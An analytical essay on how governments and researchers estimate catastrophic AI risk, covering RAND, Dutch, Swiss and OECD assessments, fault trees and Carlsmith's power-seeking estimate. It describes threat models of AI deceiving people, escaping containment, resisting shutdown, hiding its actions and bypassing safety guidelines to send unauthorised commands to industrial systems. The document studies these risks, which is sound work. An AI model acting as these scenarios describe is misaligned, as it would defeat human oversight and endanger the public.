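The assessment lists ways to respond to and recover from every other hazard, but it marks this category "not applicable" for AI because there are too many undefined routes to catastrophe. A government can still prepare for the consequences without knowing the route, as Britain began to do in 2026 for incidents involving AI agents.

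### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, does not estimate a probability. Michael Vermeer and colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that they examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate).

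People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, so an AI system would still have to find and kill the survivors. Vermeer's Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, presents pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises Vermeer's view that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

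Malicious geoengineering could nevertheless prove the hypothesis wrong. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. If an AI system could get enough of them made and released, it might heat the planet until no region was habitable.

The researchers concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled important physical systems, could persuade or deceive people into helping, and could keep running without human maintenance. This list may be the study's most useful result, since a government can look for signs of each condition without agreeing on a probability.

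The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study pays too little attention to what happens after people lose control. An AI system in charge of the world would not need a single weapon that killed everyone. It could order some people to kill others, and it could take as long as it wanted. This is a good objection to the argument from human resilience, but it assumes that people have already lost control, and the likelihood of that is in dispute.

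Even if Vermeer and colleagues are right about extinction, their finding provides little evidence about global catastrophe as Congress defined it. A disease that left 800,000 survivors worldwide would be the worst disaster in human history, but it would not count as extinction.

### Too unreliable for policy?

The best-known argument against using such probabilities comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar cases, such as past car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physical laws, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that expressing it as a number makes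 it look more rigorous without making it so.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill with very rare events. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and none of them happens. The probability of that outcome is 37% if the forecasts were correct and 99% if the true chance of each disaster was 0.01%. The record can't rule out that the forecaster overestimated the danger a hundredfold.

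Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a disputed guess about extinction isn't one. They still favour government policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible, but oppose burdensome restrictions on AI development.

In November 2026 they still emphasised measures of this kind, although they expected rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected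 defence.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging the likelihood. A government that refuses a precaution is acting as though the danger is too unlikely to justify the precaution, and one that waits for better evidence is betting that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that citizens may reasonably demand stronger evidence for a restriction than for leaving people alone. That principle is defensible, but it only decides who should bear the risk of a mistake, and the government still has to consider how likely the mistake is.

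### When a rough judgement is enough

A break-even calculation shows how precise the judgement needs to be. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would completely prevent a loss of 1,000. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves 1,000*p* on average, so it is worth taking whenever *p* is above 1%. An official who thinks the probability is between 3% and 30% can approve the precaution without narrowing the range.

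Few precautions work perfectly. If C is the cost, L the loss and *e* the fraction of the loss that the precaution prevents, the break-even probability is

p* = C / (e × L)

A precaution that prevents only half the loss of 1,000 needs a probability above 2%.

Willis and colleagues discuss a definition under which a global catastrophe does more than $10 trillion in damage or kills over 10 million people. Suppose the loss is exactly $10 trillion. A hypothetical monitoring programme that costs $1 billion and prevents a tenth of the damage would break even if the probability of catastrophe were 0.1%. A hypothetical pause in AI development that costs $500 billion and prevents all the damage would break even at 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 20% should both pay for the monitoring, but they will disagree about the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics therefore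 don't need a precise estimate to judge cheap precautions, but their dispute matters for expensive ones.

The other inputs can be just as uncertain as the probability. Nobody knows what fraction of the damage a pause would prevent. A pause might even increase the danger if less careful developers carried on. It would also delay the benefits of AI, including any help against other catastrophes, so the calculation should count that delay against a pause. The RAND team uses "net risk" to mean the risk that remains after allowing for benefits and safeguards.

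The size of the loss depends partly on ethics, so two officials with identical beliefs about AI could reach opposite decisions. Willis and colleagues cite a calculation that another 80 trillion people could be born, about 10,000 times as many as are alive today. If extinction is the loss in the first example and future lives count equally, the break-even probability falls from 1% to one in a million, and almost any precaution that might work looks worthwhile. Critics quoted in the assessment object that counting future lives this way would allow future generations to dictate to the present one.

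### Two numbers instead of one

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. One alternative is the theory of belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It lets an analyst leave some confidence uncommitted instead of dividing all of it between "yes" and "no".

Suppose an analyst asks whether AI will cause a global catastrophe within 30 years, and decides that the evidence gives 2% support to "yes" and 68% to "no", with the other 30% uncommitted. The *belief* in a catastrophe is 2%, the part that the evidence directly supports. The *plausibility* is 32%, the part that the evidence does not count against. A single figure of 17%, halfway between them, would not show how little the analyst knows.

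The two figures, 2% and 32%, can be compared with the probability at which each policy breaks even. The monitoring programme breaks even at 0.1%, which is below both figures, so the government should fund it. The pause breaks even at 5%, which lies between them, so the evidence does not settle whether to pause. New research would help with that decision if it moved both figures to the same side of 5%.

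The method works badly when experts contradict each other, as they often do about AI. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and the other is 99% sure of concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards everything on which the doctors contradict each other. Only the tumour remains, so the rule treats it as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. An agency that combined the views of AI optimists and pessimists this way could get a similarly absurd answer, so it would do better to publish the two assessments separately.

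### Plans that limit regret

The RAND team responds to deep uncertainty by looking for strategies that hold up across many futures. Team member Robert Lempert helped develop robust decision making, the computer-based version of this approach. Analysts test a proposed plan in simulated futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, revise it to cope with them and test it again. Decision-makers then weigh the remaining weaknesses against the cost of fixing them.

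One common measure of failure is regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result any available plan could have achieved in the same future. The invented figures below give the total cost of three AI policies, including any damage they fail to prevent.

| Policy | AI proves safe | Serious incident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Monitor AI systems and rehearse shutdowns | 10 | 50 | 410 |
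| License developers strictly | 100 | 105 | 150 |

If there is a catastrophe, strict licensing costs 150 and monitoring costs 410, so a government that chose monitoring has a regret of 260, the worst that monitoring can produce. The worst regret is 850 for doing nothing and 100 for licensing, so a government that wants to minimize its worst regret should choose licensing.

But if the analysts leave out the catastrophe column because they find it implausible, the worst regret becomes 50 for doing nothing, 10 for monitoring and 100 for licensing. Monitoring is now the best choice and licensing the worst. The analysts' decision about which futures to include determined the result, even though they never stated a probability.

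Including a catastrophe without considering its likelihood can also lead to a poor choice. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance and AI otherwise proves safe, monitoring costs 14 on average and licensing about 100. Licensing has the lower average cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 26%. Careful users of robust decision making often return to a break-even probability like this one at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before another plan became preferable.

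Robust decision making also needs a model that connects each policy to its results. The US Bureau of Reclamation has used the method to plan for water shortages in the Colorado River basin, where engineers can simulate river flows and reservoirs. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little rigorous modelling of any kind. Without such models, analysts can use a computer to test a policy in thousands of futures, but they have to guess how well the policy would work in each.

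A government can avoid some hard choices with a plan that changes over time, as the RAND team recommends. For example, it could start with monitoring and add strict licensing if warning signs appear. This approach depends on the warning arriving before the catastrophe. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario gives reason to doubt that it would, because the AI system in that scenario hides what it is doing.

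### What Washington did next

There is little public evidence that the assessment has changed federal policy. It was advice to the department, and RAND states that its findings do not necessarily reflect official views. In January 2025, after the assessment came out, President Trump revoked one of the main safeguards described in its AI chapter, President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure.

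Besides the report, the Act requires the department to add a strategy for catastrophes to each of the plans federal agencies use to coordinate emergency responses. The strategy must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, including if several levels of critical infrastructure were destroyed or offline for a long time. Officials could plan for that outcome without deciding how likely AI was to cause it. The Act also calls for a national exercise to test the strategy.

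Outside the executive branch, discussion has moved towards actions that do not depend on a forecast. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting of Congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu with experts from RAND and elsewhere. They looked for steps against misuse, proliferation and loss of control that the government would not later regret. Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous systems could threaten national security and global stability, though the timing was uncertain.

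RAND has also run the kind of exercise its 2024 team recommended. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of exercises about government preparedness for advanced AI. It proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, more intelligence work and closer monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, and it provides playbooks for using these capabilities. These proposals and playbooks partly fill in the "not applicable" box in the 2024 assessment.

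In 2024, RAND researchers described catastrophe from a "supercapable" AI as a thought exercise rather than a concern based on evidence. In September 2026, however, RAND published a paper on US strategy for superintelligence. *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, also from RAND, introduces the paper by noting that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible.

The law's timetable does not account for changes this fast. Congress required the first report by December 2023 and another every ten years, so the next is not due until December 2033. If the time horizons of AI models kept doubling every seven months, as METR found they did between 2019 and 2025, they would double about 17 times between reports.

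## How other countries' risk assessments treat AI and how far they agree

Comparing national risk assessments can show whether separate teams arrive at similar numbers for the same hazard. The Netherlands is a good place to start because it publishes its method, its scores and a separate official judgement on AI.

Experts scored the scenarios in the Dutch assessment in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Ministers confirmed in the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) that the assessment remains part of the government-wide framework, along with a security strategy that runs until 2029.

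### A "slumbering threat" in the Netherlands

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) covers more than 60 scenarios, from natural disasters to cyberattacks, under nine themes, none of which is AI. Seven organisations, including the public health institute and both intelligence services, form the core of the network that wrote it.

Experts scored each scenario for its likelihood over five years and its impact on six national interests, such as physical safety and the economy. The same period applies to attacks and accidents, unlike in the British register, which uses a different period for each.

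| Dutch scenario | Chance within five years | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic slightly worse than Covid-19 | 0.5–5% | Catastrophic |
| Flood from the sea | 0.05–0.5% | Catastrophic |
| Saudi Arabia and Iran use nuclear weapons | Under 0.05% | Very serious |
| Islamic State takes power in Morocco | Under 0.05% | Very serious |
| Advanced cyberattacks using AI | No score | No score |

The Dutch analysts call AI-based cyberattacks a "slumbering threat", meaning one that does little harm now but could do a great deal in 10 to 20 years. They describe such threats in words but do not score them. The chart for cyber threats has seven scenarios, including ransomware in hospitals and an attack on a cloud provider, and none is about AI. AI does appear in a scored scenario in which Russia uses deepfakes and other methods to inflame Dutch arguments about refugees and Covid-19. The experts thought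 an operation of this kind had a better than even chance of happening within five years.

The experts scored an Islamic State takeover of Morocco, so, as in Britain, lack of precedent can't be the reason AI has no score. The method's "wild cards" category would suit loss of control. It covers events that are conceivable but hard to picture, with very uncertain and probably large consequences, but wild cards, like slumbering threats, aren't scored.

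If the analysts did score an AI scenario, they might underestimate its impact. They rated the impact of most of their cyber scenarios as fairly limited, and they warn that the difficulty of predicting the effects of a digital failure influenced those ratings. They could not tell, for example, which vital services would stop in the attack on a cloud provider. They also expected most disruptions to be short, because companies have a commercial reason to repair their systems quickly. That expectation is sensible for an ordinary outage, but it would not hold for an AI system that resisted attempts to shut it down.

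The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts has since published its *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2025). A regional summary, Veiligheidsregio Brabant-Noord's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024), reports that the risk from most threats has risen.

### "Very small", but how small?

The two Dutch intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism (NCTV) examined AI separately in *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). They judged that AI would probably strengthen nearly every existing threat to the country, because it lets hackers, spies and terrorists do quickly and cheaply what used to take skill, time and money. They sorted these threats by the same six national interests but chose not to assess how large a threat AI was.

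They also considered loss of control, and wrote that no system of the time could survive on its own, copy itself and adapt, although recent research had shown that new models could do some of the relevant tasks. They called the chance that AI taking control would ever affect national security "very small" for the time being.

"Very small" isn't a term on the Dutch likelihood scale, so a reader can't tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million. The chart does include other unlikely hazards. A flood from the sea is in the second-lowest likelihood band, and the Dutch have spent generations building defences against it. The services also wrote that AI would "certainly" not mean the end of humanity, which is a much stronger claim than their evidence about the systems of 2024 could support. They published their analysis in December 2024, before the incidents with AI agents that British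 ministers described in 2026.

Clingendael, an institute for international relations that belongs to the analysts' network, has since interviewed experts about AI. It concluded that nobody knows how much further the technology can improve, which makes prediction "impossible" and scenario planning very difficult. That is a good argument against giving a precise figure, but a weaker one against using the Dutch scale, because most of its likelihood bands span a factor of ten.

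### Switzerland's separate chart for attacks

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) has experts rate the plausibility of attacks instead of estimating their likelihood. Its report *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* explains that the likelihood of a deliberate act is difficult to determine. The experts based their ratings on the perpetrator's intent and ability and on whether the scenario was technically and organisationally feasible. The FOCP plots attacks on a separate chart, which shows an index of plausibility against damage in billions of Swiss francs.

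About 270 experts took part in the national risk analysis by Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP), which has files on 44 hazards. The FOCP used the Delphi method, in which experts typically give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. According to Swissinfo's *Pandemics, electricity shortages considered biggest risks for Switzerland*, the greatest risks were a pandemic and an electricity shortage, though new measures had reduced the risk of a shortage since 2020.

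An index of plausibility is easier to defend than a percentage based on little evidence, but it would separate misuse of AI from loss of control even more sharply than Britain's two time periods do, because the two would presumably be on different charts with no common measure of probability. Measuring damage in francs has an advantage for catastrophes, because a scale in money can keep rising, whereas the British and Dutch scales for deaths have open-ended top bands that begin at 1,000 and 10,000 deaths respectively.

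### One hazard, several answers

The best test of these methods is a hazard that several countries share. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a report from the Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich, compares estimates from nine European countries and the reinsurance company Swiss Re for five such hazards: pandemics, electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. It reports "noteworthy differences" in both likelihood and impact, even though the countries' exposure to these hazards is correlated.

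Some differences in impact are reasonable, since one country's power grid may withstand a solar storm better than another's. Differences in likelihood are harder to justify, because a large solar storm affects the whole continent. But two countries that agree on how often storms of each size occur can still publish different likelihoods if they plan for storms of different sizes. If one plans for a storm that comes once in 30 years and its neighbour for one that comes once in 200 years, the chance over five years is about 16% for the first storm and 2.5% for the second.

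The choice of scenario has had this effect within a single country. Dutch analysts used to assess a flood of the Randstad, the urban area that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam. In 2022 they switched to a flood of Flevoland and part of the north, which was enough to raise the likelihood of "flood from the sea" by one band, whether or not the sea had become more dangerous.

Pandemic estimates show a similar gap between countries, even though people in Britain and the Netherlands catch the same viruses. The Dutch put the chance of their pandemic scenario at 0.5 to 5% over five years, and the British put theirs at 5 to 25%, so the two ranges meet only at 5%. The British scenario is also far deadlier than Covid-19 was in Britain, which should make it less likely than the Dutch one. The comparison is rough, because the British death toll assumes no countermeasures and the two assessments are four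 years apart.

The scales also differ. An event that has a 30% chance of happening within five years and would kill 2,000 people would be in the top band of the British scales for both likelihood and deaths, but in the fourth of five bands on the Dutch ones. Someone who compared the charts without reading the definitions would think the British faced a greater danger.

Even the hazards on a country's list change over time. Countries in the EU's civil protection scheme must send the European Commission a summary of their risks every three years. The European Commission (2025) reports that 24 of 34 countries named animal and plant diseases as a key risk in 2018, but only 18 of 37 did in 2023. It notes that Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Moldova and Ukraine joined in the meantime. But even if none of those four named the diseases, the share among the other countries fell from 71% to 55%.

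### Why the assessments don't line up

In *National disaster risk assessments in Europe*, Pursiainen and Rød (2021) looked for the causes. All 28 countries then in the EU and three others had sent material to the Commission, but the researchers found only eight assessments in public sources. They graded these on how each country defined risk, what steps it followed and how sound its methods were.

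The eight countries presented their results in different forms. Denmark, Finland and Sweden described their risks in words, and Italy calculated figures. The Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Britain used bands such as low, medium and high. Finland's assessment did not define risk clearly, and most countries discussed uncertainty only in general terms. Pursiainen and Rød concluded that the assessments were too uneven in quality and too diverse in method for a scientifically sound comparison.

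The countries also assessed risks for different purposes. The Nordic countries were moving towards assessing their ability to cope, which can be more useful to an emergency planner than a probability. Only one of the eight countries compared its risks with a formal level of acceptable risk. Sweden's civil contingencies agency thought it very difficult, "if not impossible", to set such a level, and the Commission stopped asking countries for one in 2019 because the question was political.

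Pursiainen and Rød acknowledge that the grades are subjective, and the assessments date from 2015 to 2019. They expect published assessments to be better than average, so the sample probably makes Europe's assessments look better than they are. The Commission has since issued a questionnaire to make the summaries more alike, but Pursiainen and Rød point out that it did not resolve the disagreements about method.

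### What a difference over AI would mean

How a country classifies AI is weak evidence of how exposed it is to AI risks. Italy's 2018 assessment covered only natural hazards, such as earthquakes and forest fires, so it would have left out AI however dangerous Italian officials thought it was. The Netherlands classifies AI-based attacks as a slumbering threat partly because experts scored the scenarios in early 2022.

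For loss of control, national exposure should differ even less than it does for a pandemic. People in many countries use the same few frontier models, and an AI system that spread through computer networks would not stop at a border. The chance that such an event begins somewhere in the world does not depend on which government estimates it, so if the Dutch put it at 0.1% and the Swiss at 10%, either at least one of them would be badly wrong or they would be describing different events. Governments could reasonably differ on the consequences, since some countries rely more on AI in hospitals and power grids. They could also differ on what they can do about the risk, since few have a frontier developer within their jurisdiction.

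British officials, the Dutch security services and the RAND team in the United States all describe AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. All three groups started from a list of established hazards or national interests and asked what AI would do to each, an approach that favours that answer. They also read much of the same research, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

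A national risk assessment can still help a country compare its own risks, because errors shared by the scores partly cancel, as they do in comparisons of reactor designs. This cancellation would help less with an AI scenario, because its score would be based on almost no historical record.

Several governments could measure the problem with little effort by giving their experts the same written scenario for loss of control, with the same time period and bands, and publishing all the scores. Because the experts would all be scoring the same event, the spread in likelihood would show how much the scores depend on the choice of experts and how each country questions them. The Commission already asks for information on cross-border risks and on risks with a low probability and a high impact, and loss of control arguably belongs in both groups. The next summaries are due at the end of 2026 under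 the Commission's three-year schedule.

### The OECD's approach to risks without a record

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is made up mostly of wealthy democracies. Its *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* judges how well a government prepares for new dangers rather than how large those dangers are. An emerging critical risk is one that matters to the whole nation and is either new or changing under unfamiliar conditions, which describes frontier AI well.

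In the OECD's seven-step framework, a government looks for new risks, assesses them and shares what it learns, checks its own capabilities for gaps, decides what to recommend, runs exercises, writes plans it can adapt, and carries out the recommendations. A "maturity model" describes five levels for each step, from "nascent", where officials only react to events, to "pioneering", where they keep improving their methods and work closely with other countries and outside groups.

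The OECD applied the model to four countries, using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials.

| Country | How it looks for new risks | A weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Ministries monitor global data, and one assessment binds them all | Turning recommendations into matching budgets and plans |
| Ireland | Two national assessments, with public consultation | No regular exercises for emerging risks |
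| South Korea | A dedicated centre, with a committee that meets twice a year | Agencies need not respond to follow-up letters |
| United States | Each part of the Department of Homeland Security has its own method | No direct link from findings to budgets |

This approach is useful for AI because officials can agree that nobody has rehearsed for a loss of control, even if their estimates of its probability differ a hundredfold. South Korea reorganised its system after the 2022 crowd crush in Itaewon, Seoul, and now includes crowd disasters and electric vehicle fires in its national drills. A government could similarly add a scenario about AI agents to its drills.

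However, the model measures procedure, so a government could follow every step, reach the "leading" level and still miss the most important risk. The OECD has not tested whether highly rated countries spot new risks earlier or suffer less harm from them, and it relies partly on officials' accounts of their own work. It describes the model as a starting point that needs further development.

The framework is also little help in choosing between risks. In 2023 an OECD expert group listed 36 possible future risks from AI, and its members rated how important each was and how much governments could do about it. The resulting ten priorities include AI systems whose objectives do not match human values, AI disasters in critical systems, invasions of privacy and rising inequality. The members did not estimate likelihoods, so governments cannot use the list, or the British scenarios for 2030, to rank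 spending. South Korea and the United States have a similar difficulty with risks in general. The OECD found that South Korea still struggles to rank deeply uncertain risks, and that the US department has no robust way to detect changes in a risk and bring them to its leaders' attention.

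## Fault trees for loss of control of AI

If several governments scored the same loss-of-control scenario, each would still have to explain where its number came from. Rasmussen's team could explain its numbers because its fault trees traced a meltdown back to failures of pumps and valves. Researchers have tried to break down loss of control similarly, using a tree with no numbers, a chain of six probabilities, and a spreadsheet for assessing particular AI systems.

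### A tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a scenario in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. A "takeoff" follows, in which each version builds a more intelligent one, until a superintelligence can dominate the world. It then uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum don't say how many deaths would count as a catastrophe, but they assume that a superintelligence merely having power over humanity does not, so losing control is a step towards the catastrophe in their tree.

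Near the top of the tree, an AND gate joins six conditions:

1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any one of these is missing, the catastrophe doesn't happen. The first three give the AI its power, and the last three determine how it uses that power.

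Further down the tree, OR gates join alternative routes. The seed AI could be a new design, a computer copy of a whole human brain, or something else. Copying a brain has an AND gate because it takes three steps, which are scanning the brain, converting the scan into a digital model and running the model. One of the new designs is a system that is worse than people at most things but especially good at AI research. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario begins in a similar way.

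The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can affect a fault tree's result more than any probability in it. Containment has two parts, limits on the takeoff and barriers around the resulting superintelligence. Barrett and Baum first join the failures of these parts with "or", but then use "and" in their explanation. Only "and" fits their definition, because an AI that takes off but stays behind its barriers gains no power over anyone. If each part independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of containment failing would be 1% with an AND gate and 19% with an OR gate.

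For the AI's goals, they openly leave the gate undecided and label it "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before launch: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, openness to correction, and anything else. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether developers would need all four. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail:

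0.3⁴ = 0.008, or about 1%

If developers need all four, a single failure is enough:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, or 76%

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. An analyst who thought the two versions equally likely would get about 38%. The analyst should probably research which version is right next, because better estimates of the 30% would change the answer much less.

The tree also shows where people could intervene. For example, review boards could stop risky projects, and confinement could limit what an AI can reach. Support for safety research connects to 30 boxes because the tree has three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each could fail, and two periods when the failure could occur, before and during takeoff.

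Barrett and Baum gave none of the boxes a probability, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. The tree is still useful as a checklist, but it leaves out AI agents that evade shutdown without becoming superintelligent, like those in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario. A government is likely to face that kind of emergency before one involving superintelligence.

### Six premises and 5%

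In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a numerical estimate of the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It does not require a seed AI or a takeoff.

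Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
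| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The fourth row may be more useful to a government than the last. It implies a 14% chance that AI systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, whether or not humanity recovers. That would be a catastrophe under almost any national definition. The sixth premise is that losing control would itself be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers nearly certain. Barrett and Baum settled this question by assumption.

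The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Giving every premise a probability of 90% yields 0.9⁶, or 53%, about ten times Carlsmith's figure. Using low and high values for the premises, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%, and reported that even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind.

In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress can't fully explain the increase within the original chain, because even if the first two premises were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to 9.9%. To get above 10%, Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of those four, which concern whether people can build safe systems and stop unsafe ones.

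The same arithmetic applies when updating the estimate in late 2026. Rapid progress is good evidence for the first premise and investment is good evidence for the second, but together they can at most double the original estimate. A bigger change has to come from evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people can correct them.

### Do long chains mislead?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

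The multiplication was correct, so any error was in the inputs. The later stages should have had higher probabilities, because a candidate who had survived the first four would have shown that the forecaster had misjudged the race. People find it hard to estimate the probability of the next step while imagining that they have already been wrong several times.

The same mistake could lower an estimate for AI. Suppose the third and fifth premises both depend on whether AI is hard to control, and there is a 50% chance that it is. Each premise has a 70% chance of being true if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each then has a 40% chance overall, as in Carlsmith's table. But if the third premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, and the chance of the fifth rises to 62.5%. An analyst who missed this would report an overall probability of 5% instead of 8%.

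People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. If ten steps are each practically certain but are given 90%, the result is only 35%. The number of steps is also partly the author's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument, but it treats the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use as a separate step, while Carlsmith includes it in the description of the systems. Someone who added this claim to Carlsmith's chain at 80%, without changing anything else, would count the same doubt twice and lower the result by a fifth.

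One reply is that Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, so the chain is valid if Carlsmith really imagined the earlier premises coming true when estimating each later one. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, but acknowledges that this is weak reassurance, having by then become used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better defence is that chains protect against the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, because multiplying makes people lower their overall estimate for each detail they add.

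A separate objection is that the chain leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and cases in which badly designed goals cause a catastrophe without any system seeking power. If those routes had a combined 3% chance and were independent of the first, the total would rise from 5% to about 8%. Carlsmith replies that the estimate was meant to cover only one route. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe.

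Adding a box marked "other", as Barrett and Baum do throughout their tree, may not be enough to fix this. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. When they removed several main branches, the share of failures that people assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to nearly half, but it rose only to 14%. People also judged a cause to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one, so a tree with many detailed routes to disaster can raise an estimate, just as a long chain can lower it.

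It therefore makes sense to estimate the probability of the same catastrophe in several ways, such as with a long chain, a short chain and a direct guess, and to publish all the estimates. If the estimates differ by a factor of ten, readers will know how much the result depends on the diagram.

### Starting from the machine

Wisakanto and colleagues start from a particular AI system and ask what harm it could do. Their framework, PRA for AI, covers misuse and accidents as well as loss of control. It gives assessors a taxonomy with four main categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access and tools, and the parts of society or nature it could affect. Each category divides into finer levels, down to single hazards, and assessors add their own.

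For each item in the taxonomy, assessors first ask what new harm would be possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed fixed. For example, they might imagine an agent whose planning is as good as it could plausibly get. They then consider both competence and incompetence, since a system can do damage by succeeding at something nobody wanted or by failing at something people relied on. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of items, such as planning skill combined with access to a company's servers.

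Assessors then write a pathway from the system to the people it harms. They can work forward from a capability, as in an event tree, or backward from a harm, as in a fault tree. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* lists events that could start a pathway, including a hostile user bypassing a model's safeguards, further training that changes its behaviour, and a sudden jump in its capabilities.

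The severity scale has six levels, starting at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The multipliers between levels grow from roughly 21 to 34, 55, 89 and 144, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this scale because harm from AI could cascade through society. The scale distinguishes disasters that would all get a 5 for impact in the British register, but it still puts human extinction at the same level as an event that kills one person in sixteen.

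There are also nine likelihood levels, most spanning a factor of ten, with the highest covering chances of 1 in 10 or more. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The framework handles uncertainty mainly by making assessors write it down. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each score, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members make their estimates separately and compare reasons wherever they differ widely. If they still disagree, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate.

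### One hazard, from entry to report card

The published paper by Wisakanto and colleagues has no fully scored example, so the probabilities below are invented, but the pathway uses the paper's examples and the scores come from its tables. Suppose a team is assessing an AI agent over five years and has reached the "reasoning" capability group.

| Part of the pathway | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Skill at combining several kinds of reasoning and planning |
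| First hazard | The agent gets round its safety guidelines |
| Intermediate step | It sends unauthorised commands to industrial control systems |
| How the harm spreads | Compounding: serious harm occurs only if other things go wrong too |
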